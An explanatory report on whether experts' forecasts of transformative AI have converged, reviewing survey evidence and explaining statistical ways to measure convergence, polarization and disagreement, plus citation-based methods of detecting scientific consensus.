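# Has Expert Disagreement About Transformative AI Narrowed, and How Could We Tell?

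## What experts disagree about, and what narrowing would mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI researchers, company executives, economists and specialist forecasters have published widely differing estimates of when it might arrive and what effects it would have. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, describes "immense disagreement" in which some experts expect AI to displace human labor entirely by 2027 and others expect it to be an important but normal technology.

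In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, given as either a single year or a probability for each year. Timelines have become shorter. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, covers five groups of forecasters, all of which moved their estimates earlier in recent years. Whether the forecasts have also moved closer together is a separate and harder question, because they can all move earlier without the gaps between them shrinking.

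### The terms

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) gives the rough definition above, then a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could be capable of all the work human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned most of the world's wages. Or it could be the surveillance or weapons technology that drives the transition. The definition doesn't require a machine that resembles a human mind, and a system with superhuman ability in only a few fields might qualify.

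Open Philanthropy later found that most readers took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than intended, on the scale of the "4th industrial revolution" that businesspeople talk about. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence (2019)* adds that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

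Survey researchers therefore tend to ask what machines can do. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about two such milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The pooled answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it. Two forecasters whose dates are seventy years apart may therefore just have answered different questions.

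The label HLMI has no fixed meaning. Survey authors a decade ago used it for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* restricts it to cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, a reading that the survey's instruction rules out.

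The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is even looser. It roughly means AI as capable as people across most mental work, but Sarma and colleagues list eight related definitions in use, from AI that can do "most economically valuable work" to AI that can automate AI research. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither offered a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

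A few months earlier, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that answers forecasting questions every month, had given a median date of 2050 for AGI. Their definition, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was demanding. It required a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The date was also conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Huang and the panel may well disagree about the state of AI, but those two statements don't show by how much.

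### Three disputes

Arguments about AI timelines usually mix disputes about when transformative AI will arrive, how it will affect the economy and society, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. People can agree on any one of these and still disagree widely about the others.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. The gaps can be long. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, though software spreads faster than wiring. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

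In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disagreement about the speed of AI progress from disagreement about its effects. They asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, proven forecasters and the public to predict the American economy, first with no conditions and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Fixing the speed mostly failed to bring the experts' economic forecasts together, as it should have if they differed mainly over speed. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI affects an economy, and the economists' forecasts, fairly tightly clustered at first, spread out under the rapid scenario. Experts could therefore agree on a date for AGI and still have most of their economic disagreements left to resolve.

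Surveys need to ask about catastrophe separately from timelines, because someone who expects HLMI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2090 can give the same probability that it ends badly. In practice, early dates and high risk often go together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters of whom half expected HLMI by 2030 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked researchers three versions of a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the means ranged from about 14% to 19%.

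### Who counts as an expert

Croxton (2026) reported in the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for a government technology outlet, that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain, which is a higher bar than AGI. The LEAP experts gave 2050 for AGI, and both sources' use of the word "expert" is defensible.

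Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences understand the technology, and surveys can reach thousands of them. But Grace and colleagues point out that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Their record on nearer-term questions is mixed at best. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

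Laboratory leaders and staff see systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours judges that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but notes that they are also the people most likely to be enthusiastic about AI and have money to raise. Safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, are also self-selected, since people rarely take up that work unless they already think the danger is serious. Epoch AI describes the views of its early-dates group as fairly common in the AI safety community. That group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research, but it underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

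Economists know how earlier technologies spread and how they affected growth and employment. Superforecasters are generalists who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. That skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away, and in one 2022 exercise, superforecasters' predictions about the growth of computing power for AI training soon turned out to be wrong.

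No group has a proven record of forecasting transformative AI, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of it. No profession is devoted to the question either. In the 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky observed that the question draws on neuroscience, growth economics, history and philosophy as well as computer science, and that no job or credential makes someone an expert on it. Karnofsky compared relying on AI researchers alone to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

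Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects much more within professional groups than between them. The median views of economists and AI company employees could therefore become identical while most of the disagreement remained within each group.

### Three patterns of change

Convergence means that different people's forecasts on the same question move closer together. Polarization means that forecasts gather into separate camps, with agreement within each camp and a wide gap between them. In a parallel shift, most forecasts move in the same direction and the distances between them stay the same. The invented figures below show the year by which each of ten forecasters gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and three ways their answers might look some years later.

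| Forecaster | Before | After convergence | After polarization | After a parallel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2040 | 2048 | 2031 | 2030 |
| B | 2045 | 2049 | 2032 | 2035 |
| C | 2050 | 2050 | 2033 | 2040 |
| D | 2055 | 2051 | 2034 | 2045 |
| E | 2060 | 2052 | 2035 | 2050 |
| F | 2065 | 2053 | 2070 | 2055 |
| G | 2070 | 2054 | 2071 | 2060 |
| H | 2075 | 2055 | 2072 | 2065 |
| I | 2080 | 2056 | 2073 | 2070 |
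| J | 2085 | 2057 | 2074 | 2075 |
| Median | 2062.5 | 2052.5 | 2052.5 | 2052.5 |
| Earliest to latest | 45 years | 9 years | 43 years | 45 years |

The median and mean both move ten years earlier in all three cases, so the headline "experts now expect AGI a decade sooner" would fit any of them. The range from the earliest to the latest date distinguishes convergence from the other two cases, but it is nearly the same for polarization and a parallel shift. Polarization is visible only in the individual answers, which fall into separate camps with no dates between 2035 and 2070.

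A similar split appeared when the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked experts in 2026 how concentrated the most advanced AI would be in 2035. About 46% expected a few actors to keep control of it, 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, and few took a position in between. CFR attributes the split to disagreement over whether AI progress will keep requiring enormous computing power or breakthroughs will make it cheap. A single survey can show only that camps exist. Detecting polarization takes at least two surveys, because polarization is a change over time.

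Those readings should ideally come from the same people, to avoid what statisticians call a composition effect. If three newcomers with early dates replaced forecasters H, I and J, the spread would shrink even though nobody had changed their mind.

### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

Between-forecaster disagreement is how far apart different people's forecasts are. Within-forecaster uncertainty is how widely one person spreads probability over the possible answers. If ten people each give a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2040, they agree completely, but each of them is very uncertain. If five are instead sure that it will and five are sure that it won't, the average is still 50%, but nobody is uncertain and the disagreement is as large as it can be.

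LEAP's figures contain examples of both. In 2026 the median expert put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, subject to the same condition as before. That 26-year range reflects a typical individual's uncertainty. In 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, which reflects disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation across all the questions in the panel's early rounds.

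Pooled forecasts mix each expert's uncertainty with disagreement between experts. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves, so a wide average could come from people who are each unsure or from confident people who disagree. The confidence band around their HLMI forecast was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, but they warned readers that this reflected a larger sample, which makes the estimate of the average more precise, and not converging predictions.

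### The evidence, and why governments should care

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether forecasts have narrowed:

- In a repeated cross-section, researchers put the same questions to a new sample each time, as Grace and colleagues did in 2016, 2022 and 2023.
- In a panel, they go back to the same people: 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters took part in both the first round, in 2025, and the eighth, in 2026.
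- On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers post probabilities and revise them as news arrives.
- Dated public predictions let readers compare a person's views over time; Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 when writing in 2016, and more than 10% in 2021.
- In structured debates, such as one that the Forecasting Research Institute held with 22 forecasters and specialists, people who disagree search for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute.

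A government would have reason to plan differently for each of the three patterns. If forecasts converged on the early 2030s, officials could work backward from that date to decide when laws and inspectors had to be ready. Convergence would not prove the forecasters right, though, since they can come to agree by reading the same few reports. If forecasts polarized as in the table, the average of about 2052 would be a poor date to plan around, because none of the ten forecasters expects it. Officials would do better to prepare for both camps' futures and watch for evidence of which is more likely. A parallel shift would move every forecast earlier, but officials would still not know which one to plan around.

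Some would prefer to wait for agreement. Climate scientists also once disagreed vehemently, and reached a consensus only through sustained work in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Karnofsky concedes that discussion of transformative AI has been small, homogeneous and insular, but argues that a mature field might take too long to form. 80,000 Hours argues that if 30% of experts say an airplane will explode and 70% say it will not, the lack of consensus is no reason to ignore the risk. This analogy works well for easy precautions, such as staying off a plane. For drastic ones, such as halting an industry or rebuilding a welfare system, the size and source of the split matter more. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to tell governments whether they differ over facts, over models of how AI develops, or over values, and they rank this clarity above consensus.

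## How to measure the spread of forecasts

An analyst has to choose how to measure the spread of forecasts before saying whether it has narrowed, because the same forecasts can move closer together by one measure and stay just as far apart by another. The examples below use invented forecasters to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Years or ratios

Suppose five people each estimate how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. In one survey they answer 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years. In a later survey they answer 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 years.

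A common measure of spread is the interquartile range. Line the answers up in order and subtract the one a quarter of the way along from the one three-quarters of the way along. With five answers these are the second and the fourth, so the interquartile range falls from 80 − 20 = 60 years to 24 − 6 = 18. Another common measure is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

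SD = √[ Σ(xᵢ − mean)² / n ]

It falls from about 54.6 years to 16.4. On both measures the disagreement has shrunk by 70%.

But each forecaster only multiplied their answer by 0.3, so the most patient one still expects to wait 16 times as long as the least patient. The standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the answers measures spread in ratios. Because ln(0.3x) = ln(0.3) + ln(x), multiplying every answer by 0.3 moves every logarithm by about −1.2, so the distances between them, and therefore the standard deviation, don't change.

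| Measure | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range | 60 years | 18 years |
| Standard deviation | 54.6 years | 16.4 years |
| Upper quartile divided by lower quartile | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the logarithms | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A logarithmic standard deviation of 0.98 means that answers typically lie within a factor of about 2.7 of the middle answer, since e to the power 0.98 is about 2.7. These five people's answers moved closer together in years, but the ratios between them did not change.

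Years are the right scale for working out the consequences of planning for the wrong date. A government that prepares for the lower quartile when the upper one turns out to be right is ready 60 years too soon in the first survey and 18 years too soon in the second. But a smaller gap in years can still make planning harder. If an agency needs eight years to hire and train inspectors, all five forecasters in the first survey agree that it has time, while two in the second think it is already too late.

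To measure whether people have come to agree about how AI develops, it is better to compare their forecasts of the time remaining by ratio than by the gap in years. Suppose two passengers disagree about the speed of their train. With 400 kilometers to go, one thinks it is going 100 kilometers an hour and expects to arrive in four hours, while the other thinks it is going 50 and expects to arrive in eight. With 100 kilometers to go, they expect to arrive in one hour and two hours. The gap has shrunk from four hours to one, but the ratio is still two to one because they disagree about the speed as much as before. If forecasters of AGI differ mainly over the speed of progress, their dates will get closer together in the same way as AI improves.

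Ratios mislead in a different way as the date draws near. Suppose that seven years pass after the first survey and nobody changes their mind about the calendar year. The waiting times are now 3, 13, 33, 73 and 153 years. The interquartile range is still 60 years, but the ratio between the quartiles has risen from 4 to 5.6 and the logarithmic standard deviation from 0.98 to 1.37. The five do now disagree more sharply about what the next few years will bring. But an analyst who wants to know whether anyone moved should compare the dates themselves. (Taking logarithms of the dates is no help. The logarithm of 2045 depends on when the calendar happens to start.)

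Forecast dates also can't be earlier than the present, so people with early dates can shorten their timelines only a little, while people with late dates can bring theirs forward by decades. When a whole group shortens its timelines, some narrowing in years is almost inevitable. A narrowing in both years and ratios is much better evidence that opinions have converged.

### Percentage points or log odds

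Probabilities raise the same difficulty. One person gives a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe and another gives 25%. Some years later they say 1% and 35%, so the gap between them has widened from 24.9 percentage points to 34.

Now convert each probability to log odds:

log odds = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

| | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, probability | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 points |
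| First survey, log odds | −6.9 | −1.1 | 5.8 |
| Second survey, probability | 1% | 35% | 34 points |
| Second survey, log odds | −4.6 | −0.6 | 4.0 |

On this scale the gap has narrowed by almost a third. The higher forecaster's odds used to be 333 times the lower forecaster's and are now about 53 times.

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm is proportional to probability. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the pair's forecasts first implied expected losses of 1 and 250 units, and later 10 and 350. The gap between their estimates of what a complete safeguard would be worth therefore grew from 249 units to 340.

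Log odds are the natural scale for evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, is a simple addition in log odds:

new log odds = old log odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

Two people can look as though they are polarizing even when they respond to evidence in exactly the same way. For example, one person starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and another with 25%. Both see evidence that they agree has a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning it is 10 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The first person moves to about 1% and the second to about 77%. The gap between them triples from 25 to 76 percentage points, while the gap in log odds stays at 5.8.

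In the original pair, the forecaster with the lower estimate moved as far as a likelihood ratio of 10 would justify, and the one with the higher estimate only as far as a ratio of 1.6. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the lower forecaster took the news more seriously or the higher one had already expected it.

Log odds work badly for very small answers. A forecast of exactly 0% has log odds of minus infinity, so analysts usually replace it with a small number. Choosing 0.01% instead of 0.1% lowers that person's log odds by 2.3, which is more than the narrowing in the example. Few people have thought hard about whether their probability is 0.1% or 1%, and on a survey that accepts only whole percentages, they may have had to choose between 0 and 1. A result in log odds ought to come with a second calculation that leaves out the smallest answers.

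### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

The measures so far use one number per forecaster, but many surveys ask each person for several, typically a low, a middle and a high forecast. Averaging the probability curves fitted to those answers produces a pooled distribution, whose spread reflects both each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters.

The law of total variance separates the two. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Pick a forecaster I at random, then draw an outcome Y at random from that person's curve. Writing E for an average and Var for a variance:

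Var(Y) = E[ Var(Y | I) ] + Var( E[Y | I] )

The first term on the right is the average of the forecasters' own variances, or within-forecaster uncertainty. The second is the variance of their means, or between-forecaster disagreement. To see why they add up, suppose y is an outcome drawn from the distribution of a forecaster whose mean is mᵢ, and m is the mean of everyone's forecasts. Then y − m = (y − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m). When both sides are squared and averaged over all outcomes and forecasters, the cross term disappears because y − mᵢ averages to zero for every forecaster. The averages of the two remaining squares are the two terms of the law.

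Suppose two forecasters have mean dates 10 and 30 years away, and each one's standard deviation falls from 10 years to 5.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 10 and 30 | 10 and 30 |
| Average variance within forecasters | 100 | 25 |
| Variance between their means | 100 | 100 |
| Total variance | 200 | 125 |
| Total standard deviation | 14.1 years | 11.2 years |
| Disagreement as a share of total variance | 50% | 80% |

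The two forecasters are still 20 years apart. The pooled curve has narrowed because each has become more certain of their own date, which if anything makes a compromise less likely, but on a chart the narrowing would look like an emerging consensus. The last row can mislead in the opposite direction, because disagreement rises from half of the total variance to four-fifths even though the amount of disagreement hasn't changed. The variance between the means, or its square root, is therefore a better measure of convergence than its share of the total.

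Economists have long measured disagreement among forecasters separately from each forecaster's own uncertainty. D'Amico and Orphanides (2008), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Forecasting*, tracked both for American inflation forecasts back to 1968, using a survey in which professional forecasters state probabilities. The paper also estimates how much forecasters differ in how unsure they are. This third measure is useful because a group's average uncertainty can be moderate when half its members are nearly certain and the other half are very unsure.

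For their study of AI and the American economy, Karger and colleagues extended the law to compare disagreement about the speed of AI progress with disagreement about its effects. Let Y be economic growth and let R record whether AI progress is rapid. Total variance first splits into three parts:

Var(Y) = E[ Var(Y | R, I) ] + E[ Var( E[Y | R, I] | R ) ] + Var( E[Y | R] )

The first part is each person's uncertainty within a scenario. The second is disagreement between people about what happens in a given scenario. The third is the difference between the scenarios themselves, and the same law splits it again:

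Var( E[Y | R] ) = E[ Var( E[Y | R] | I ) ] + Var( E[ E[Y | R] | I ] )

Here the first term is each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the second is disagreement between people about how likely rapid progress is.

Two forecasters are enough to show it working. Each has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point around every growth forecast.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
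|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 60% | 7% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 3% | 2% |

The average chance of rapid progress is 40%. A supplies three-quarters of that probability, so the pooled growth forecast under rapid progress is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6%. Otherwise it is 2%. The four components are then:

- Uncertainty within a scenario is 1² = 1.
- Disagreement about effects arises only under rapid progress, where A and B are 4 points apart: 0.75 × 0.25 × 4² = 3. Multiplied by the 40% chance of that scenario, this gives 1.2.
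- Uncertainty about which scenario will happen is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.20, times the squared gap between the two pooled forecasts, (6 − 2)² = 16. The result is 3.2.
- Disagreement about speed is the variance of the two probabilities, 0.2² = 0.04, times the same 16, or 0.64.

The total is 6.04. Disagreement about effects contributes nearly twice as much as disagreement about speed, even though A thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as B does. This is because the last component multiplies the disagreement about speed by the squared gap between the scenarios. If forecasters on average expect much the same economy in either scenario, even a large disagreement about speed adds almost nothing to the total. That suits a study of what drives economic disagreement, but a small last component doesn't mean that the experts largely agree about speed.

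The two versions of the law also measure disagreement slightly differently. In the example, A's overall mean is 5% and B's is 2.2%, so the simple version gives a between-forecaster variance of 1.96, whereas the two disagreement components of the longer version add up to 1.84. A difference between a figure from one version and a figure from the other should therefore not be read as a trend.

Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges under rapid progress and overall, then worked out the ranges without rapid progress by subtraction. For between 11% and 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, this gave an impossible negative variance, and they dropped those answers. Their scenarios also combined research, coding and robotics, so two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured AI with different capabilities. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about AI's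 effects was about its capabilities. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, toward faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

Curve fitting is also a weak point. The LEAP surveys usually collect the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each person's forecast, and Karger and colleagues warn in their paper on the panel that everything outside that middle half is extrapolation. Variance squares distances from the mean, so it depends heavily on those tails. For this reason, they also report the interquartile range of the experts' medians, which requires no curve fitting. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, that range was 9% to 30%.

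Medians can hide disagreement as well. Suppose one person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for AGI are 10, 20 and 30 years, and another's are 5, 20 and 60. Their medians are identical, but one expects a fairly predictable wait and the other thinks almost anything could happen. *Measuring Disagreement in Probabilistic and Density Forecasts* (2020) proposes comparing whole distributions with the Wasserstein metric, and applies it to professional forecasts of growth and inflation in the euro zone. In its simplest form the metric is the average distance between two people's forecasts at the same percentile:

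W = ∫ | A(u) − B(u) | du, for u from 0 to 1

where A(u) and B(u) are the two people's forecasts at percentile u. Using just the three percentiles above, it is roughly (5 + 0 + 30) / 3, or about 12 years of disagreement that a comparison of medians would miss completely.

A combined forecast can't be used to measure how much forecasters disagree. Forecasters often merge many opinions into a single curve designed to be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Karger and colleagues point out that such methods discard the disagreement between people. The combined forecast can become more confident while the people behind it stay as divided as before.

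### Finding camps

Variance can't detect polarization. For example, two groups of fourteen forecasters might estimate the number of years until transformative AI. In the first group, two people choose each of 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 years. In the second, seven people choose 20 years and seven choose 40. Both groups have a mean of 30 years and a standard deviation of 10 years, but only the second has split into camps.

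In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray published an index that distinguishes the two. It combines alienation, the distance between people in different groups, with identification, which grows with the size of a person's own group:

P = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ^(1+α) πⱼ | yᵢ − yⱼ |

Here πᵢ is the share of people in group i, yᵢ is that group's forecast, and α, a number above 0 and no greater than about 1.6, sets how much group size counts. If α were 0, P would be the average gap between the forecasts of two people picked at random, which is 11.4 years for the even spread and 10 for the two camps, so the even spread would count as more divided. With α = 1, P is 2 × 0.5² × 0.5 × 20 = 5 for the two camps and (1/7)³ × 560 = 1.6 for the even spread. The 560 is the sum of the gaps between the seven dates in the even spread, with each pair counted twice.

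Polarization can also rise while variance falls. Suppose half of the forecasters say 10 years, a quarter say 38 and a quarter say 42. If the two later groups then settle on 40, the variance drops slightly, from 227 to 225, because they now agree with each other. The index rises from 5.75 to 7.5, because they now form one large group instead of two small ones. Esteban and Ray made it an axiom that merging two small neighboring groups far from a large one must increase polarization.

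Some features of the index suit a panel of experts poorly. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) shows that the index's narrow form depends on treating people as infinitely divisible, so that a group could contain a third of a person. Without that assumption, a wider family of formulas satisfies the same axioms, and some of them avoid counterintuitive rankings that the original index produces. The paper also identifies the axiom that makes each additional year of distance between forecasts count at least as much as the one before. An analyst can drop that axiom alone and let the effect of distance level off. That seems sensible for timelines, because someone who expects AGI in five years would consider forecasts of 150 and 300 years about equally wrong.

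A more practical problem is deciding who belongs to the same group. If the seven people in each camp give seven different answers, from 17 to 23 and from 37 to 43, each person becomes a group of one and the index falls from 5 to about 0.8. An even spread of fourteen separate answers scores about the same. The analyst can sort answers into bins first, but the bin width then affects the result. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, handled this with an index for continuous distributions, in which each person identifies with however many others hold similar views. They also showed how to estimate the index from a sample and test for differences between groups or over time.

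The dip test, which the statisticians J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, is a separate test of whether the answers have more than one peak. It uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of forecasters who gave each date or an earlier one. The dip is the largest vertical gap between this curve and the closest cumulative curve of any single-peaked distribution. Its maximum is 0.25, which occurs when forecasters split into two equal camps and everyone within a camp gives the same date. The analyst then draws thousands of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution. If fewer than 5% of them have a dip at least as large as the real one, a single peak is an unlikely explanation.

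Round numbers can distort the test's result. People often answer 10, 20 or 50 years, and the resulting clusters can look like groups with different views. The number of peaks also depends on the scale. A single broad peak in log odds, if it is wide enough, becomes two peaks near 0% and 100% when plotted as probabilities.

### "Never" and very late dates

Some people think AGI will never arrive. If five forecasters answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and "never", there is no good way to include the last answer in an average.

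| Treatment of "never" | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 25 | 11 | 25 |
| Count it as 100 years | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| Count it as 1,000 years | 220 | 390 | 30 |

If an analyst makes up a date for a forecaster who didn't give one, the standard deviation depends almost entirely on that date. The median is much less sensitive to it, as long as the analyst keeps that forecaster in the sample.

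Leaving out "never" answers distorts comparisons over time even more. If the fifth forecaster changes from "never" to 200 years while the other four stay put, the group has moved a little closer together. But an analyst who left "never" out of the first survey will see the standard deviation rise from 11 years to 71 and report a sixfold increase in disagreement. If a forecaster instead changes from 200 years to "never" and drops out of the calculation, the group seems to converge.

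Very large forecasts can similarly distort the standard deviation. On a LEAP question about employment by occupation, the analysts lowered any growth forecast above 4,000 percentage points to 4,000. Corrections of every kind affected fewer than 1% of LEAP answers, but even 1% of answers can greatly increase the standard deviation. If 99 forecasters say zero and one says 4,000, the standard deviation is about 400 points.

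The interquartile range can still be calculated when a few forecasters answer "never", but not when more than a quarter do, because the upper quartile is then itself "never". The clearest solutions are to report the share of "never" answers separately, or to ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed year, in which case "never" becomes 0%.

A survey can also ask for a date on the assumption that AGI does arrive, as LEAP did. The dates then leave out any doubt about whether it will arrive, so two people can give identical answers while their overall forecasts differ widely. Suppose two people both say that, if AGI arrives this century, their median date is 2050 and their 75th percentile is 2065. One gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and so reaches a 50% chance overall at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.5 / 0.8), somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The other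 gives it only a 40% chance, and so never reaches 50% this century.

### Sampling error

A survey reaches only some of the people it could have reached, and a different draw would have given a different spread. For roughly bell-shaped answers, the uncertainty in a comparison of two standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, from separate samples of n₁ and n₂ people is approximately:

standard error of ln(s₂ / s₁) ≈ √[ 1 / (2(n₁ − 1)) + 1 / (2(n₂ − 1)) ]

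With 50 people in each of two surveys, the standard deviation of their forecasts would have to fall by about 24% before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 95% criterion. With 10 people in each survey it would have to fall by about half, and with 1,000 by only 6%. These figures assume that the forecasts form a bell curve. Forecast dates rarely do, so it makes sense to first take the logarithm of the number of years until each date. If a few extreme answers remain, the standard deviation would have to fall further.

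Surveying the same people twice makes a change in spread much easier to detect, because much of the sampling error is common to both surveys. If r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the standard error becomes √[ (1 − r²) / (n − 1) ]. With 50 people and a correlation of 0.8, a fall of about 15% is enough to be distinguishable from sampling error.

Interquartile ranges and polarization indices have no simple formula for sampling error, but analysts can estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, recompute the measure, and do this thousands of times. The variation among the results estimates the sampling error. In a panel, each draw has to keep a person's first and second answers together.

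Chance and unclear questions can also make opinion seem to have changed. In a survey with twenty questions, about one will show a "significant" change at the 95% level by chance alone, and that one is likely to make the headline. Unclear wording can create spread. Karger and colleagues excluded a LEAP question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways. If they had clarified the wording and asked again, the answers might well have converged without anyone changing their view of AI.

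### A checklist for claims of convergence

- Did the same people answer the same question, with the same definitions, both times?
- For dates, does the narrowing show up in ratios as well as in years? For probabilities, does it show up in log odds as well as in percentage points?
- Did people's central forecasts move together, or did only the pooled curve get narrower?
- Do the individual answers form one cluster or several?
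- How many people said "never" or 0%, and did the analysts treat those answers the same way each time?
- Is the change bigger than chance would produce in a sample of that size?

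## How other sciences detect a forming consensus

Most scientists never attach a date or a probability to what they believe, so measures of spread do little to show when, for example, cancer researchers came to agree about smoking. Sociologists and historians of science have instead looked for agreement in citations, the wording of papers, questionnaires repeated every decade, and successive estimates of the same quantity. Analysts could try all of these methods on AI forecasts, but each needs something that AI forecasting mostly lacks.

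### Who cites whom

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman introduced a method for detecting when a scientific community begins to treat a proposition as a fact. The method uses only citations, so it requires no knowledge of the science. Rival groups of researchers mostly cite their own side while a question is open. Once it is settled, everyone builds on the same core of papers and the divisions between groups matter less.

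The analyst collects the papers that match a search, links each one to the papers it cites, and has an algorithm sort them into communities that mostly cite internally. The score for this sorting is called modularity:

Q = Σ [ L_c / L − (d_c / 2L)² ], summed over communities c

L is the number of citations in the network, and L_c is the number between papers in community c. Every citation has two ends, and d_c is the number of ends that belong to community c. The first term is the share of all citations that stay inside the community, and the second is the share that would stay inside if papers cited one another at random. Suppose there are 100 citations and two equal communities. If 45 citations fall inside each community and 10 cross between them, Q is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. If 30 fall inside each and 40 cross, Q drops to 0.10. *Clusters*, a set of lecture slides on the method, uses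 a network that scores 0.5 to illustrate scientific rivalry and one that scores 0.05 to illustrate consensus.

The analyst repeats the calculation for successive windows of years, adjusts for the growing number of papers, and looks for a lasting fall. In Shwed and Bearman's climate case, the literature on whether humans cause global warming had settled by the early 1990s, according to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*. Researchers then moved on to narrower questions, such as how clouds behave in a warming climate. Shwed and Bearman's *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) calls this pattern a spiral. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical, returning to the same question, and research on vaccines and autism was flat because scientists kept answering irrelevant criticism from outside.

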